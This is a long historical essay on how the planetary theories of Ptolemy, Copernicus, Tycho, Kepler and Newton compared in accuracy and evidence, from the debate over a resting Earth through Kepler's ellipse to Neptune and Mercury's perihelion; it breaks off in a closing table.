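Goddu, in *Ptolemy, Copernicus, and Kepler on linear distances*, traces the distances in Ptolemy's *Planetary Hypotheses* to an extra assumption, that the nested spheres have little or no space between them. The Moon's greatest distance, 64 Earth radii, therefore became Mercury's least distance. Mercury's greatest and least distances are in the ratio 88 to 34, so its greatest distance, which is also Venus's least distance, is 166 Earth radii. The method gives a badly wrong result for Mars, whose least distance has to equal the Sun's greatest distance of 1,260 Earth radii. This makes Mars's epicycle nearly three times as wide as the Sun's circle,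 whereas the two are the same size if the Earth moves.

Copernicus compared his predecessors' work to a head, hands and feet taken from different bodies, which together make "a monster rather than a man". He wrote that nobody could shift one part of his own system without disrupting the rest.

### Was it simpler?

The Sun-centred system used 18 circles for longitudes and Ptolemy's used 15, so it was not simpler by that measure. In a popular story, Ptolemy needed 80 circles and Copernicus only 34. Gingerich traced the 34 to the last sentence of Copernicus's early sketch of the theory, but even that number is doubtful. The historian Ernst Zinner counted 38 by including motions that Copernicus had left out, and Copernicus himself later dropped six circles and added others.

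The 80 circles supposedly accumulated as medieval astronomers patched Ptolemy's errors with more and more epicycles. As late as 1969, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* stated that each planet had 40 to 60 epicycles by the thirteenth century. The strongest evidence against this is Gingerich's recomputation of the Alfonsine Tables, which found one epicycle for each outer planet. He also notes that astronomers left almost no recorded observations from before 1450, so they had little basis for adding circles. The online essay *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* repeats the myth by crediting Ptolemy with epicycles upon epicycles.

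According to Unruh, Copernicus needed the extra circles because he rejected the equant. If he had kept it, one circle per planet would have been enough for longitudes, and his system would have been simpler by this measure too. Gingerich grants that linking the planets' distances was a profound simplification, but it appears only when all the planets are considered together. An astronomer working on Mars alone would have found the two theories about equally complicated.

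### The case for a resting Earth

If the Earth travels round the Sun, the nearer stars should shift back and forth each year against the more distant ones. Nobody could see this shift, called stellar parallax. Good naked-eye instruments could measure to about 1′, so stars with no detectable shift had to be at least 3,400 times as far away as the Sun, or some 360 times as far as Saturn. (Unruh gives a million times the Sun's distance, far more than this accuracy requires.) Copernicus accepted this conclusion and said that the Earth's distance from the Sun is imperceptible compared with that of the stars. His opponents could fairly reply that he had added an enormous empty space to the universe to explain why nobody had found the shift.

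Tycho added a second difficulty about the size of the stars. Stars seem to have a width to the naked eye, and he estimated it at about 1′ for a star of medium brightness. A star with that apparent width, and far enough away to show no parallax, would be at least as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, or over a hundred times the width of the Sun. The eye and the air produce the apparent width, but astronomers did not know that in Tycho's day.

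The physics of falling bodies also favoured a resting Earth. Ptolemy had argued that if the Earth spun, it would fly apart, clouds would always drift west, and a dropped object would not land directly below. At Pisa, the ground moves east at about 335 metres a second, and a ball dropped from the Leaning Tower takes a little over three seconds to fall. If the ball did not share the ground's motion, it would land more than a kilometre to the west.

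Copernicus replied that the air and falling bodies share the Earth's rotation because they share its nature, and that if the heavens circled the Earth daily instead, they would have to move far faster than the Earth does when it turns. His answer was right, but he had no physics to support it. In Aristotle's physics, which most scholars accepted, a heavy body's natural motion was straight down. Galileo gave a better account of shared motion in 1632. *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* calls the tower argument correct because falling bodies do drift. But as one commenter objected, the argument implies a drift of a kilometre to the west, and the real drift is millimetres to the east.

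### Tycho's system and the phases of Venus

Tycho's system avoids both difficulties by keeping the Earth at rest, with the Sun going round it and the planets going round the Sun. Subtracting the Earth's motion from the motion of every body turns Copernicus's system into Tycho's and leaves all distances and directions within the planetary system unchanged. Tycho's outer planets therefore also appear to move backwards at opposition, his Mercury and Venus also stay near the Sun, and his planets have the same relative distances as Copernicus's. Since his Earth does not move, he did not have to explain why no stellar parallax was observed.

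One objection to this arrangement was that Mars's circle round the Sun (radius 1.52) cuts across the Sun's circle round the Earth (radius 1), and solid spheres could not cross. *Why Did Copernicus Set the Earth in Motion?* presents the historian Noel Swerdlow's conjecture that Copernicus met this problem himself and moved the Earth to keep the spheres. The objection no longer held once Tycho's measurements of the distances of comets had convinced astronomers such as Kepler that solid spheres did not exist.

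In Tycho's system, the Sun takes a year to go round the Earth. A year is also the period that a planet at the Earth's distance from the Sun should have, between the 225 days of Venus and the 687 of Mars. Copernicus's system explains this match by making the Earth one of the planets, but in Tycho's it is a coincidence. Tycho's system also requires the whole sky to turn round the Earth every day.

In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus has phases like the Moon's. It looks almost full when it is small and far away, and it is a thin crescent when it is large and near. In Ptolemy's system Venus is always closer to the Earth than the Sun is, so its sunlit side faces mostly away from us and we should never see more than a crescent. A nearly full Venus must be on the far side of the Sun, and a crescent Venus on the near side, so Venus goes round the Sun. This rules out Ptolemy's system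 but not Tycho's, in which Venus also circles the Sun and shows the same phases as in Copernicus's.

Venus's changing apparent size is much weaker evidence, although *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* treats it as a test of the Sun-centred theory. Copernicus's distances imply that Venus appears about six times as wide at its nearest as at its farthest. Ptolemy's circles give almost the same ratio, (60 + 43.17) ÷ (60 − 43.17) = 6.1, so measuring Venus's width cannot show which theory is right.

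Direct evidence that the Earth moves came much later. In the late 1720s, about forty years after Newton's *Principia*, the English astronomer James Bradley was looking for parallax when he found a different yearly shift, of about 20 arcseconds to either side. Starlight seems to come from a slightly different direction because the Earth is moving, much as falling rain seems to slant towards someone running. This effect, the aberration of light, is the same size for all stars, however distant. Friedrich Bessel measured a star's parallax in 1838, and it was about a third of an arcsecond, nearly two hundred times smaller than an instrument accurate to 1′ could detect.

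### Were the early Copernicans reasonable?

Kuhn thought that the arguments available in Copernicus's day could not decide between the two systems. In *The Copernican Revolution* he wrote that each argument relies on an appearance that either system can explain, and that the new system's harmony could appeal only to a "limited and perhaps irrational subgroup of mathematical astronomers". Gingerich likewise credits the new system to insight and a sense of beauty rather than to new observations, and thinks an astronomer could have defended it centuries earlier.

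Crupi disagrees, arguing that the explained coincidences were themselves evidence. On his criterion, an observation strongly supports a theory if it follows from the theory combined with another, independent observation, but not from the theory alone. For example, Venus passes the Sun in the sky at intervals of less than a year. If the planets and the Earth all orbit the Sun, only a planet inside the Earth's orbit can do this, and such a planet never appears opposite the Sun. The first fact about Venus therefore implies the second. The bare claim that the planets move around a resting Earth on a few circles does not connect the two facts. Both hold in Ptolemy's full theory, but only because he fixed C in the Sun's direction.

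Crupi lists nine facts of this kind. Some overlap, since he derives the frequency of backward runs from the intervals between conjunctions (passages by the Sun) and then derives the intervals from the frequency. Several independent facts remain. Kepler made much the same point in 1596, writing that a Copernican could infer one phenomenon from another.

This argument is weakest on Tycho's system, which Crupi counts as a variant of Ptolemy's. His core Earth-centred claims are broad enough to include both systems, and the nine facts do not follow from them. But anyone who adds Tycho's claim that the planets circle the Sun can derive one fact about Venus from the other just as a Copernican would, because the derivation depends only on relative positions. The coincidences are therefore strong evidence that the planets go round the Sun, but much weaker evidence that the Earth does. The philosopher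 Wesley Salmon, whom Crupi quotes, thought Tycho's system was clearly the best available until Newton.

Crupi raises the further difficulty that astronomers already knew the nine facts in the third century BC, when Aristarchus proposed a Sun-centred system, yet the proposal apparently won little support. He prefers the historian Lucio Russo's theory that Greek astronomers did accept the system and that later generations lost their work. He admits that this is far from the mainstream view, and almost no astronomical writing from the period survives to test it. A simpler answer is that the objections from falling bodies and missing parallax were as strong in Aristarchus's time as in Copernicus's.

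*The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* argues that most modern readers, judging only by the evidence of the time, would have rejected the Sun-centred system. In the comments below the essay, its author says that it deliberately overstates the Earth-centred case to counter the usual school account, and that the Sun-centred system was the more plausible one. One commenter replies that the planets' unexplained link with the Sun was a good reason to keep an open mind, but that a stationary Earth made better physical sense and the Copernicans were lucky. Another suggests that a reasonable person would have given each system a probability between 10% and 50%. That range fits the evidence of 1600 best, and it leaves room for Tycho's system as a third possibility. Galileo's observations of Venus ten years later all but eliminated Ptolemy's system, but they raised the odds of Tycho's as much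 as Copernicus's.

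## How did Kepler make Sun-centred predictions better?

In February 1600, Johannes Kepler, a mathematics teacher from Graz who had already defended Copernicus in print, came to work with Tycho Brahe near Prague. Tycho assigned him Mars, the planet with the least accurate predictions. *From the Epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's Ellipse* (Boccaletti, 2001) reports that Tycho already had a theory that put Mars within 2′ of its true longitude at opposition, but that it failed for latitudes and away from opposition. Tycho died in October 1601, and by 1605 Kepler had a theory that worked in all these cases. He published it in *Astronomia nova* (1609), which presents his work as a sequence of attempts and failures. However, *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of Tufts University lecture notes, reports that his manuscripts show a different route to the same results.

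### Measuring from the real Sun

Copernicus had measured the planets' orbits from the mean Sun, an empty point at the centre of the Earth's orbit in his system. Kepler believed that the Sun drove the planets round, which an empty point could not do, so he measured from the Sun itself.

This change corrected the latitudes. Copernicus had made the tilt of Mars's orbit rock back and forth, and Kepler remarked that he had been ignorant of his own riches. Kepler assumed instead that the orbit lay in a plane through the real Sun, measured the tilt by three methods, and got a constant 1°50′ each time.

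The same belief led Kepler to re-examine the Earth's motion. If the Sun drives every planet, the Earth should speed up when it is nearer the Sun, as the others do. Earlier astronomers had given it (or the Sun, in Earth-centred systems) a steady motion on an off-centre circle, without an equant. Kepler tested this using Mars as a fixed mark. Mars returns to the same place every 687 days, while the Earth is somewhere else each time, so sightings made 687 days apart locate the Earth relative to one point. He found that the Earth needed an equant too, and that the centre of its orbit was only half as far from the Sun as astronomers had thought. The old model got the Earth's distance from the Sun wrong by up to nearly 2%, enough to shift the predicted position of Mars by more than a degree when it is close to us. Predictions for all the planets depend on where the Earth is, so this correction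 improved them all.

### The vicarious hypothesis

For Mars's own orbit, Kepler began by adapting Ptolemy's design to a Sun-centred system. Mars moved on a circle, with the Sun on one side of the centre and an equant on the other. Ptolemy had made the two offsets from the centre equal, so three oppositions were enough to determine them. Kepler let their ratio vary, so he needed four. He used the oppositions of 1587, 1591, 1593 and 1595 and searched by trial and error for offsets that fitted them all. He reported going through the procedure at least seventy times.

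For a circle of radius 100,000, Kepler placed the Sun 11,332 from the centre and the equant 7,232 from the centre. The model matched the longitudes of all twelve oppositions available to him, ten observed by Tycho and two by himself, to within 2′12″. He had used only four of them to set the model's numbers, so the other eight were a test of it.

Kepler then checked the distances. Away from opposition, the Sun, the Earth and Mars form a triangle, and he could work out its angles and so the relative lengths of its sides. Latitudes at opposition gave a second check, because Mars's orbit is tilted and the planet appears further from the ecliptic when it is nearer to us. Both checks put the centre of the orbit about halfway from the Sun to the equant, whereas the fitted model put it 0.61 of the way. Kepler called the model his "vicarious" hypothesis, meaning a stand-in.

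When Kepler moved the centre to the halfway point, as Ptolemy would have done, the distances became correct but the longitudes were off by up to 8′ in the octants, the parts of the orbit about 45° from its near and far points. This error was about a quarter of the Moon's width, and far smaller than the errors of any tables then in use. But Kepler trusted Tycho's observations to be more accurate than that, and he later wrote that these eight minutes had "led the way to the reformation of all of astronomy".

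### Where the 8′ comes from

Let M be the angle that Mars would have covered since its nearest point to the Sun if it had moved at constant speed. Let e be the eccentricity, which is the distance from the Sun to the centre of the orbit as a fraction of the orbit's radius (or, for an ellipse, of half its longest diameter). For Mars, e is about 0.093. Gallavotti (2008), in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, gives the planet's direction as seen from the Sun in both models. Counting from the near point and leaving out terms in e³ and higher powers, the formulas are:

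Ellipse: M + 2e sin M + (5/4)e² sin 2M

Circle with equal offsets and an equant: M + 2e sin M + e² sin 2M

The term 2e sin M, which reaches 10.7° for Mars, is the same in both formulas, so Ptolemy's equant accounts for nearly all of the planet's uneven motion. The formulas differ by (1/4)e² sin 2M. For Mars this difference reaches 7.4′ at the octants, where M is 45°, 135°, 225° or 315°. The terms in e³ raise this maximum to nearly 9′ on the half of the orbit nearer the Sun and lower it to about 6′ on the other half.

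The same algebra shows how Kepler's stand-in hid the error. Suppose that the Sun is at a distance s from the centre and the equant at a distance q on the other side. The direction of Mars is then

M + (s + q) sin M + ½s(s + q) sin 2M

The middle term depends only on the total offset, so any split of 2e between s and q gives it correctly. The last term matches the ellipse's only if s is (5/4)e, which leaves (3/4)e for q. Rushkin derived this 5 to 3 ratio in 2015. Kepler had found a ratio of 4.7 to 3 through seventy trials.

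With the 5 to 3 split, the largest longitude error falls to about 2′. But the near point of the orbit is now 1 − (5/4)e from the Sun instead of 1 − e, so the distance is wrong by e/4, or 2.3% of the orbit's radius. Kepler had fitted the model to longitudes at opposition, when the Earth lies on the line from the Sun to Mars and an error along that line does not change the longitude we see. Some weeks before or after a close opposition, we see Mars at an angle to that line, and the same distance error shifts it by about 2° in the sky, some sixty times the error at opposition.

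This also counts against Rushkin's suggestion that Ptolemy could have improved his model with the 5 to 3 split and perhaps postponed the ellipse by some decades. Rushkin assumes that distances did not matter to Ptolemy because he could not measure them, but the size of Mars's loops depends on them, and Ptolemy chose equal offsets to match that size. The 5 to 3 split would have improved his longitudes at opposition but made his predicted loop sizes less accurate.

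### From the circle to the ellipse

Kepler suspected that the circle, the equant, or both were wrong. He replaced the equant first. He reasoned that if the Sun's force weakened with distance, a planet's speed should be inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun, so the time it spends on a short arc should be proportional to that distance. To find the time for a longer stretch, he divided half the orbit into 180 arcs of one degree and added up their distances from the Sun. This was so laborious that he instead used the area swept out by the line from the Sun to the planet. He knew that the substitution was not strictly valid, but it worked for the Earth to within 34″.

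When Kepler applied the area rule to Mars on a circle, he again found an error of about 8′ in the octants, but in the opposite direction. The last term for a circle with the area rule is (3/2)e² sin 2M. Its coefficient of 3/2 is 1/4 more than the ellipse's 5/4, while the equant's coefficient of 1 is 1/4 less. Kepler concluded that the orbit had to bow inwards at the sides, and he confirmed this by triangulating three points on it.

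He first tried an egg-shaped oval, which he derived from a physical theory and a small epicycle, and spent much of the next few years on its geometry. He then measured the orbit again, which required the direction of Mars from the Sun on many dates. He could safely take these directions from the vicarious hypothesis, a model he had already rejected, because they were the one quantity it was known to get right. Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008) reports that the true path lay midway between the oval and the circle, and that the physical reasoning behind the oval "went up in smoke".

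The gap between the circle and the true path was widest at the sides, where it was 0.00432 of the radius. *Kepler's Differential Equations* (2011) translates the passage in which Kepler relates how he came "perhaps by chance" on the secant of 5°18′, the largest angle that the Sun and the centre of the orbit make as seen from Mars. The secant is 1.00429, which exceeds 1 by almost exactly the gap. This gave him a rule for the planet's distance r from the Sun:

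r = a(1 − e cos E)

Here a is half the length of the orbit, and E is an angle measured at its centre. The distances now agreed with Tycho's observations, but Kepler did not see at once that the rule led to an ellipse. He tried another curve, which he called puffy-cheeked, and rejected it because of a calculation mistake, although it would also have matched the observations. Newton later said that Kepler had only guessed that the orbit was an ellipse. This is unfair to Kepler's years of triangulation, but Newton was right in one respect. The observations narrowed the choice to a few nearly identical curves, and Kepler picked the ellipse because he could connect it with a physical cause.

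His results, with one he added in 1618, became Kepler's three laws. They hold only approximately, because the planets also pull on one another.

1. A planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, one of two points placed symmetrically on the long axis. The distances from the two foci to any point on the ellipse add up to the same total.
2. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.
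3. The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and √(1.524³) = 1.88, its period in years.

To find Mars on a given date, an astronomer works out M and then solves M = E − e sin E for E. There is no exact formula for E, but when M is 45°, trial and error gives 49.0°. Mars is therefore 53.2° past its near point and 1.43 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is on average. Combining this with the Earth's position gives the longitude in the sky. The equal-offset circle would have put Mars 53.0° past its near point.

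| Path and timing | Coefficient of sin 2M | Largest longitude error, seen from the Sun | Largest distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, equal offsets, equant | e² | about 8′ | 0.4% |
| Circle, offsets 5 to 3, equant | (5/4)e² | about 2′ | 2.3% |
| Circle, area law | (3/2)e² | about 8′, the other way | 0.4% |
| Ellipse, equant at the empty focus | e² | about 8′ | under 0.1% |
| Ellipse, area law | (5/4)e² | the standard | the standard |

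The ellipse improves longitude predictions only in combination with the area law. As the fourth row shows, if the planet instead moves at a steady angular speed as seen from the focus without the Sun, its predicted longitude is no more accurate than with Ptolemy's equal offsets.

### The Rudolphine Tables and the transit of 1631

Kepler spent the next two decades extending the theory to the other planets and the Moon, and published the Rudolphine Tables in 1627. Tufts University's *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014) estimates that they were 10 to 100 times more accurate than anything before. The Complete Dictionary's figure of nearly 100 times is fair for the old tables' worst errors but too high for their typical ones, because the Copernican forecasts in Tycho's notebooks were typically less than a degree out and Kepler's own could still be a few arcminutes out.

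Kepler also used the tables to predict that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631, a transit nobody had ever seen. This was a severe test because Mercury's longitude and latitude both had to be right to within 16′, half the Sun's apparent width, and astronomers could rarely observe the planet well. In Paris, Pierre Gassendi projected the Sun's image onto a screen in a dark room. He started watching two days early in case Kepler was wrong, and saw a small black dot crossing the disc on the predicted day.

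According to Smith (2014), in *Pierre Gassendi and the Transit of Mercury*, Kepler's tables were off by 13′ in longitude and about 1′ in latitude for the transit. Philips Lansbergen's tables were off by more than 1° in longitude, and those of Longomontanus, once Tycho's chief assistant, by more than 4°. Gingerich (2005), in *Credentialing Kepler*, describes Lansbergen's tables as a variant of the Copernican Prutenic Tables, so their error is a fair guide to how accurate revised Copernican tables could be.

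The size of Kepler's error is less certain than these figures suggest. According to Observatoire de la Côte d'Azur's *P. Gassendi and the Mercury transit of 1631*, the transit came nearly five hours before the time Kepler had given. Mercury crossed the Sun at about 6′ an hour, so five hours would mean an error of about 30′ rather than 13′. Even an error of 30′ would be less than half of Lansbergen's.

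Kepler's forecasts were also less reliable than his tables. He announced that there would be no transit of Venus between 1631 and 1761, but his tables predicted one in 1639, and the English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks saw it. By the middle of the century, astronomers in Italy, France, Germany and England had published easier versions of the tables. After 1631 nearly all serious astronomers used the ellipse, but according to Smith almost nobody used the area law, because solving for E was tedious. Most put an equant at the empty focus instead, which brought back the 8′ error for Mars.

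### Data, geometry or a physical cause?

Much of the improvement came from better data. Tycho's observations replaced the outdated parameters behind the old tables' largest errors, and they also revealed the 8′ gap for Mars. The same gap, (1/4)e², is about 2′ for Jupiter, 3′ for Saturn and a quarter of an arcminute for the Earth, all too small for Tycho's instruments to show reliably. It is about 36′ for Mercury, but Mercury never comes to opposition, where the view from the Earth matches the view from the Sun. Only Mars had both a large enough eccentricity and the right kind of observations, so Kepler assumed the ellipse for the other planets. He was also lucky that the data were not more precise. *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) points out that more precise measurements would have revealed the small pulls of the other planets, which could have led him astray.

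Data alone was not enough, however. Longomontanus had worked with Tycho for years, and his tables were still more than 4° out for Mercury in 1631. A single transit cannot show how much Kepler's geometry helped in general, but the calculations for Mars give a rough idea. Correcting the Earth's orbit removed errors of more than a degree. The ellipse and the area law are the most famous part of Kepler's work, but together they improved the forecasts less, removing an error of 8′ as seen from the Sun, or up to half a degree as seen from the Earth.

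The accuracy did not depend on a moving Earth either. According to the notes from Tufts University, all of Kepler's improvements could be transferred to Tycho's system, or even Ptolemy's, with comparable results.

Kepler's search for a physical cause improved his predictions only indirectly, by determining which models he tried and which he gave up. The cause he proposed was wrong. He thought that the rotating Sun swept the planets round with a magnetic force, and that magnetic fibres in each planet made it approach the Sun and recede again. But the search was his reason for measuring from the real Sun, for giving the Earth an equant and for looking for a law of speed. It also explains why he abandoned the vicarious hypothesis, which would have been enough for an astronomer who wanted only longitudes at opposition. It also led him to lose years working on the oval. On balance it helped, mainly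 because he kept checking its results against distances and latitudes as well as longitudes.

Other astronomers could use the tables without accepting any of this, and most did. Longomontanus was more reluctant. In a letter of June 1638, seven years after the transit, he praised Kepler's "incredible efforts" but would not fully approve the Rudolphine Tables because they rested on physical speculation (quoted in Omodeo, 2015).

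## What did Newton's law of gravity add?

By 1680 astronomers had seven methods for calculating a planet's position on a given date. According to Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, all seven were accurate to within about 5′. They differed mainly in how they timed the planet's motion along Kepler's ellipse, and observations could not settle which was right. Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) gave a reason to prefer Kepler's area law by deriving the planets' motions from a force. Astronomers later used the same force to calculate effects that no existing curve described.

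### One rule for every pair of bodies

Newton started from three laws of motion.

1. A body stays at rest, or keeps moving in a straight line at a steady speed, unless a force acts on it.
2. A force changes a body's velocity in the direction of the force, at a rate equal to the force divided by the body's mass. This rate is the acceleration.
3. If one body pulls another, the second pulls the first equally hard in the opposite direction.

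Newton also added the law of gravitation. Any two bodies attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so anything at a distance r from a mass M accelerates towards it at GM/r².

Newton checked his inverse-square rule on the Moon. Objects near the ground accelerate downwards at 9.81 metres per second per second. The Moon is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is, so it should accelerate 3,600 times less, at 0.0027. It needs that acceleration to go round a circle of radius 384,400 km in 27.3 days.

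If the masses, positions and velocities of a group of bodies are known on one date, the laws give their positions on any later date:

1. Use the positions to work out the pull between every pair of bodies.
2. Add up the pulls on each body and divide by its mass to get its acceleration.
3. Move every body forward for a short time at its present velocity, then change its velocity by the acceleration multiplied by that time.
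4. Start again from the new positions.

In one day the Earth travels about 2.6 million km, and the Sun's pull draws it about 22,000 km away from a straight line. For Mars the figures are 2.1 million km and 9,500 km. These small daily deflections bend each planet's path round the Sun. Computers now calculate orbits in this way, in much finer steps. Before computers, astronomers started from a Kepler ellipse, calculated the departures from it that the other planets' pulls would cause, called perturbations, and then repeated the calculation with the disturbed orbit.

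### Why the ellipse and the area law follow

The area law follows from the direction of the pull alone. Without a pull, a planet would move in a straight line and cover equal distances each day. The triangles between the Sun and the planet's successive positions would have equal bases and the same height, and so equal areas. If the Sun gave the planet one sharp tug a day, each tug would shift the planet's next position parallel to the line from the Sun to the planet. That line is one side of the next triangle, and sliding the opposite corner parallel to a side leaves the area unchanged. As the tugs become smaller and more frequent, they approach a continuous pull, and the areas stay equal.

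The ellipse depends on the strength of the pull. Let h be twice the area swept out per unit of time, which is constant. The planet's angle round the Sun, θ, then grows at the rate h/r², while its velocity changes at the rate GM/r². Dividing one by the other removes r. For each degree the planet travels round the Sun, its velocity therefore changes by the same amount, however far away it is, and the direction of the change turns steadily with the planet. Working back from the velocity to the position gives

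r = (h²/GM) / (1 + e cos θ)

This is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus if e is less than 1. A faster body has an e of 1 or more and passes the Sun only once.

Newton's first proof started from the ellipse and derived the force. *Newton's Principia*, by Smeenk and Schliesser, traces it to a nine-page paper he wrote in 1684 after the astronomer Edmond Halley asked him about the problem. But observed ellipses alone were weak evidence for an inverse-square force. A pull that grows in proportion to distance also produces an ellipse, with the Sun at its centre instead of at a focus, and the planets' orbits are so nearly circular that it is hard to tell which position the Sun occupies.

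Newton relied instead on Kepler's third law and on the fact that the planets' orbits hardly turn. He proved that if the exponent in the force law exceeds 2 by a small amount δ, a nearly circular orbit turns forward by about 180° × δ on each circuit, so even a tiny δ would become noticeable after enough circuits.

### Orbits that never repeat

The law applies to every pair of bodies, so Kepler's laws would hold exactly only for a single planet alone with the Sun. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and when the two planets are closest, it pulls on Saturn about 1/220 as hard as the Sun does. Within weeks of finishing his 1684 paper, Newton wrote in a revised draft that "each time a planet revolves it traces a fresh orbit", one that depends on the motions of all the planets together. In the same passage, which stayed unpublished for two centuries, he said that defining such motions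 by exact laws that allowed easy calculation was beyond "the force of any human mind".

The Moon was the first serious test of Newton's law, because the Sun disturbs its orbit strongly. The orbit itself rotates once in a little under nine years, and Newton could account for only half of that rate. In the 1740s the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated a period of about 19 years, according to *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (2015), and proposed an extra force that weakened with the fourth power of distance, which would have matched the Moon's motion. By 1749 he had extended the calculation to include how the Sun's pull changes the orbit on which it acts. This gave the missing half of the rate, and he dropped the extra force.

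### The 900-year oscillation of Jupiter and Saturn

Kepler had noticed that, compared with ancient records, Jupiter seemed to be speeding up and Saturn slowing down. Around 1700, according to *A Kepler's note on secular inequalities* (2014), Halley compared recent positions with Ptolemy's and fitted a steady rate of change to each planet, without giving a cause. The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler tried to derive the changes from gravity in the 1740s, but found that both planets should change in the same direction.

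The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace solved the problem in 1785. *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012) reconstructs his reasoning. If the two planets were disturbing each other, the theory required Saturn's slowing to be 2.32 times Jupiter's speeding up. Halley's figures gave 2.42, which was close enough to suggest that gravity was responsible. But Laplace had also shown that, to a first approximation, the planets' pulls on each other could not cause a permanent drift. He therefore looked for an oscillation slow enough to be mistaken for one.

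Laplace traced slow changes in the speeds of Jupiter and Saturn to their orbital periods, 4,332.6 days for Jupiter and 10,759.3 for Saturn. Five orbits of Jupiter take 21,663 days, almost the same as the 21,519 days Saturn takes for two. So every third time Jupiter overtakes Saturn, it does so in nearly the same part of the sky. If the orbits were circles round a common centre, the pulls before and after each meeting would cancel out. Because the orbits are off-centre, a little of the pull is left over each time, and these remainders add up in one direction for about 450 years before they reverse. The mismatch between 21,663 and 21,519 days gives a full cycle of about 884 years.

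*Chaos in the Solar System* puts the effect on longitude at about 21′ for Jupiter and 49′ for Saturn, while Smith gives a figure of up to 60′ for Saturn. Halley's straight line fitted one slope of this wave and would have been badly wrong once the wave reversed direction.

Laplace did not have to choose the planets' masses to fit the oscillation, because he could calculate them from the orbits of their moons. For a circular orbit, the law of gravitation gives a central mass proportional to r³/T², where r is the orbit's radius and T is its period. Callisto orbits Jupiter at 0.012585 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and takes 16.69 days. Jupiter's mass as a fraction of the Sun's is therefore 0.012585³ × (365.25/16.69)², or about 1/1047. Laplace used 1/1067.

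### A comet and a planet

Newton and Halley noticed that the comets of 1607 and 1682 had followed nearly the same path, and concluded that they were one comet with a period of about 75 years. If the next orbit had taken exactly as long as the last, the comet would have passed closest to the Sun in August 1757. Clairaut calculated how long Jupiter and Saturn would delay it. In November 1758 he announced a delay of 618 days, which put the passage in mid-April 1759, and warned that he might be off by a month. The comet passed closest to the Sun on 13 March 1759.

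Clairaut predicted a delay of about 20 months, and the actual delay was about 19. An average of past intervals could not have been as accurate. According to *Halley's Comet Over New Zealand In 1910* (2026), Philip Cowell and Andrew Crommelin accounted for the pulls of all the planets when they predicted the comet's 1910 return, and were off by three days.

The next success came from an error in the predicted position of Uranus, which William Herschel had discovered in 1781. By the mid-1840s the planet was about 2′ from its calculated place, even after astronomers had allowed for Jupiter and Saturn. One suggestion was that the inverse-square law broke down at such distances, but Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England assumed that the law held and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the error. On 23 September 1846, the night Le Verrier's letter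 reached Berlin, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) puts the planet within 1° of Le Verrier's predicted position and 10° from Adams's.

Smith points out that both men overestimated Neptune's mass and predicted a markedly elongated orbit, when its actual orbit is nearly circular. They got its direction right largely because the observations spanned 1821, when Uranus passed Neptune and the pull between them was strongest.

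### What a misfit can reveal

A forecaster who finds an error in a fitted curve can always add another term. The error may have a physical cause, or the type of curve may be unsuitable, and the fit cannot show which. Smith argues that with a law of force, an error that remains after a correct calculation must come from something real that the calculation left out, unless the law itself is wrong. Whatever was left out should have other effects that astronomers can check. Neptune, for example, was visible through a telescope, had a moon from which its mass could be calculated, and disturbed Saturn as well as Uranus.

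The same law also applies beyond planetary tables. In 1749 the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert worked out the Moon's mass from an 18-year nodding of the Earth's axis, then used it to derive the axis's 26,000-year wobble. Laplace later calculated the tides from the pulls of the Moon and the Sun. Newton's own account of the tides was much rougher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, he ignored the Earth's rotation and overestimated the Moon's force by more than a factor of two. He did better with comets. His calculated path for the comet of 1723 was never more than 1′ from the observed one.

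A less famous example is perhaps the strongest. In 1919 the mathematician Ernest Brown published a theory of the Moon with more than 1,400 terms derived from gravity and one that he had added to match the observations. Without the added term, the Moon strayed from its predicted position by up to 15 arcseconds in a cycle of about 225 years. In 1939 the British astronomer Harold Spencer Jones showed that Mercury and the Sun strayed in step with it, each in proportion to its speed across the sky. The deviations arose because astronomers had been telling the time by the Earth's rotation, which is slightly uneven, as atomic clocks later confirmed. An error in any of the larger gravitational terms would have hidden the pattern.

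By about 1900, predictions of the planets' positions were accurate to within a few arcseconds, roughly a hundred times better than was possible with Kepler's rules alone. Better observations and statistics contributed to this improvement. The close agreement was also partly the result of astronomers adjusting masses and orbits to fit the data.

### Mercury and the planet that was not there

Mercury's orbit turns slowly, so its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves forwards. Measured from the Earth, the perihelion advances by about 5,601 arcseconds (″) a century. The wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,026″ of this, because it shifts the point from which astronomers measure longitude. The pulls of the other planets account for 532″, which leaves 43″ unaccounted for.

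Le Verrier discovered the excess in 1859, estimating it at 38″, and the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 43″ in 1882. As he had for Uranus, Le Verrier proposed unseen matter, this time closer to the Sun and perhaps a planet, which people named Vulcan. Observers reported many sightings, and according to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014), the search was one reason for eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908. Nobody found credible evidence of it. Newcomb rejected several other hidden masses because they would have disturbed the neighbouring planets in ways nobody saw.

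The alternative was to adjust the law. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016. By Newton's rule, this turns the orbit by 180° × 0.00000016, or 0.104″, on each circuit. Mercury makes 415 circuits a century, so the total is 43″ per century. Newcomb built the correction into his tables for all four inner planets. The table below uses Smith's figures, and the excess is the motion, in arcseconds per century, that Newtonian theory leaves unexplained according to later observations.

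| Planet | Unexplained excess | Newcomb's correction | General relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.11 ± 0.45 | 43.37 | 42.98 |
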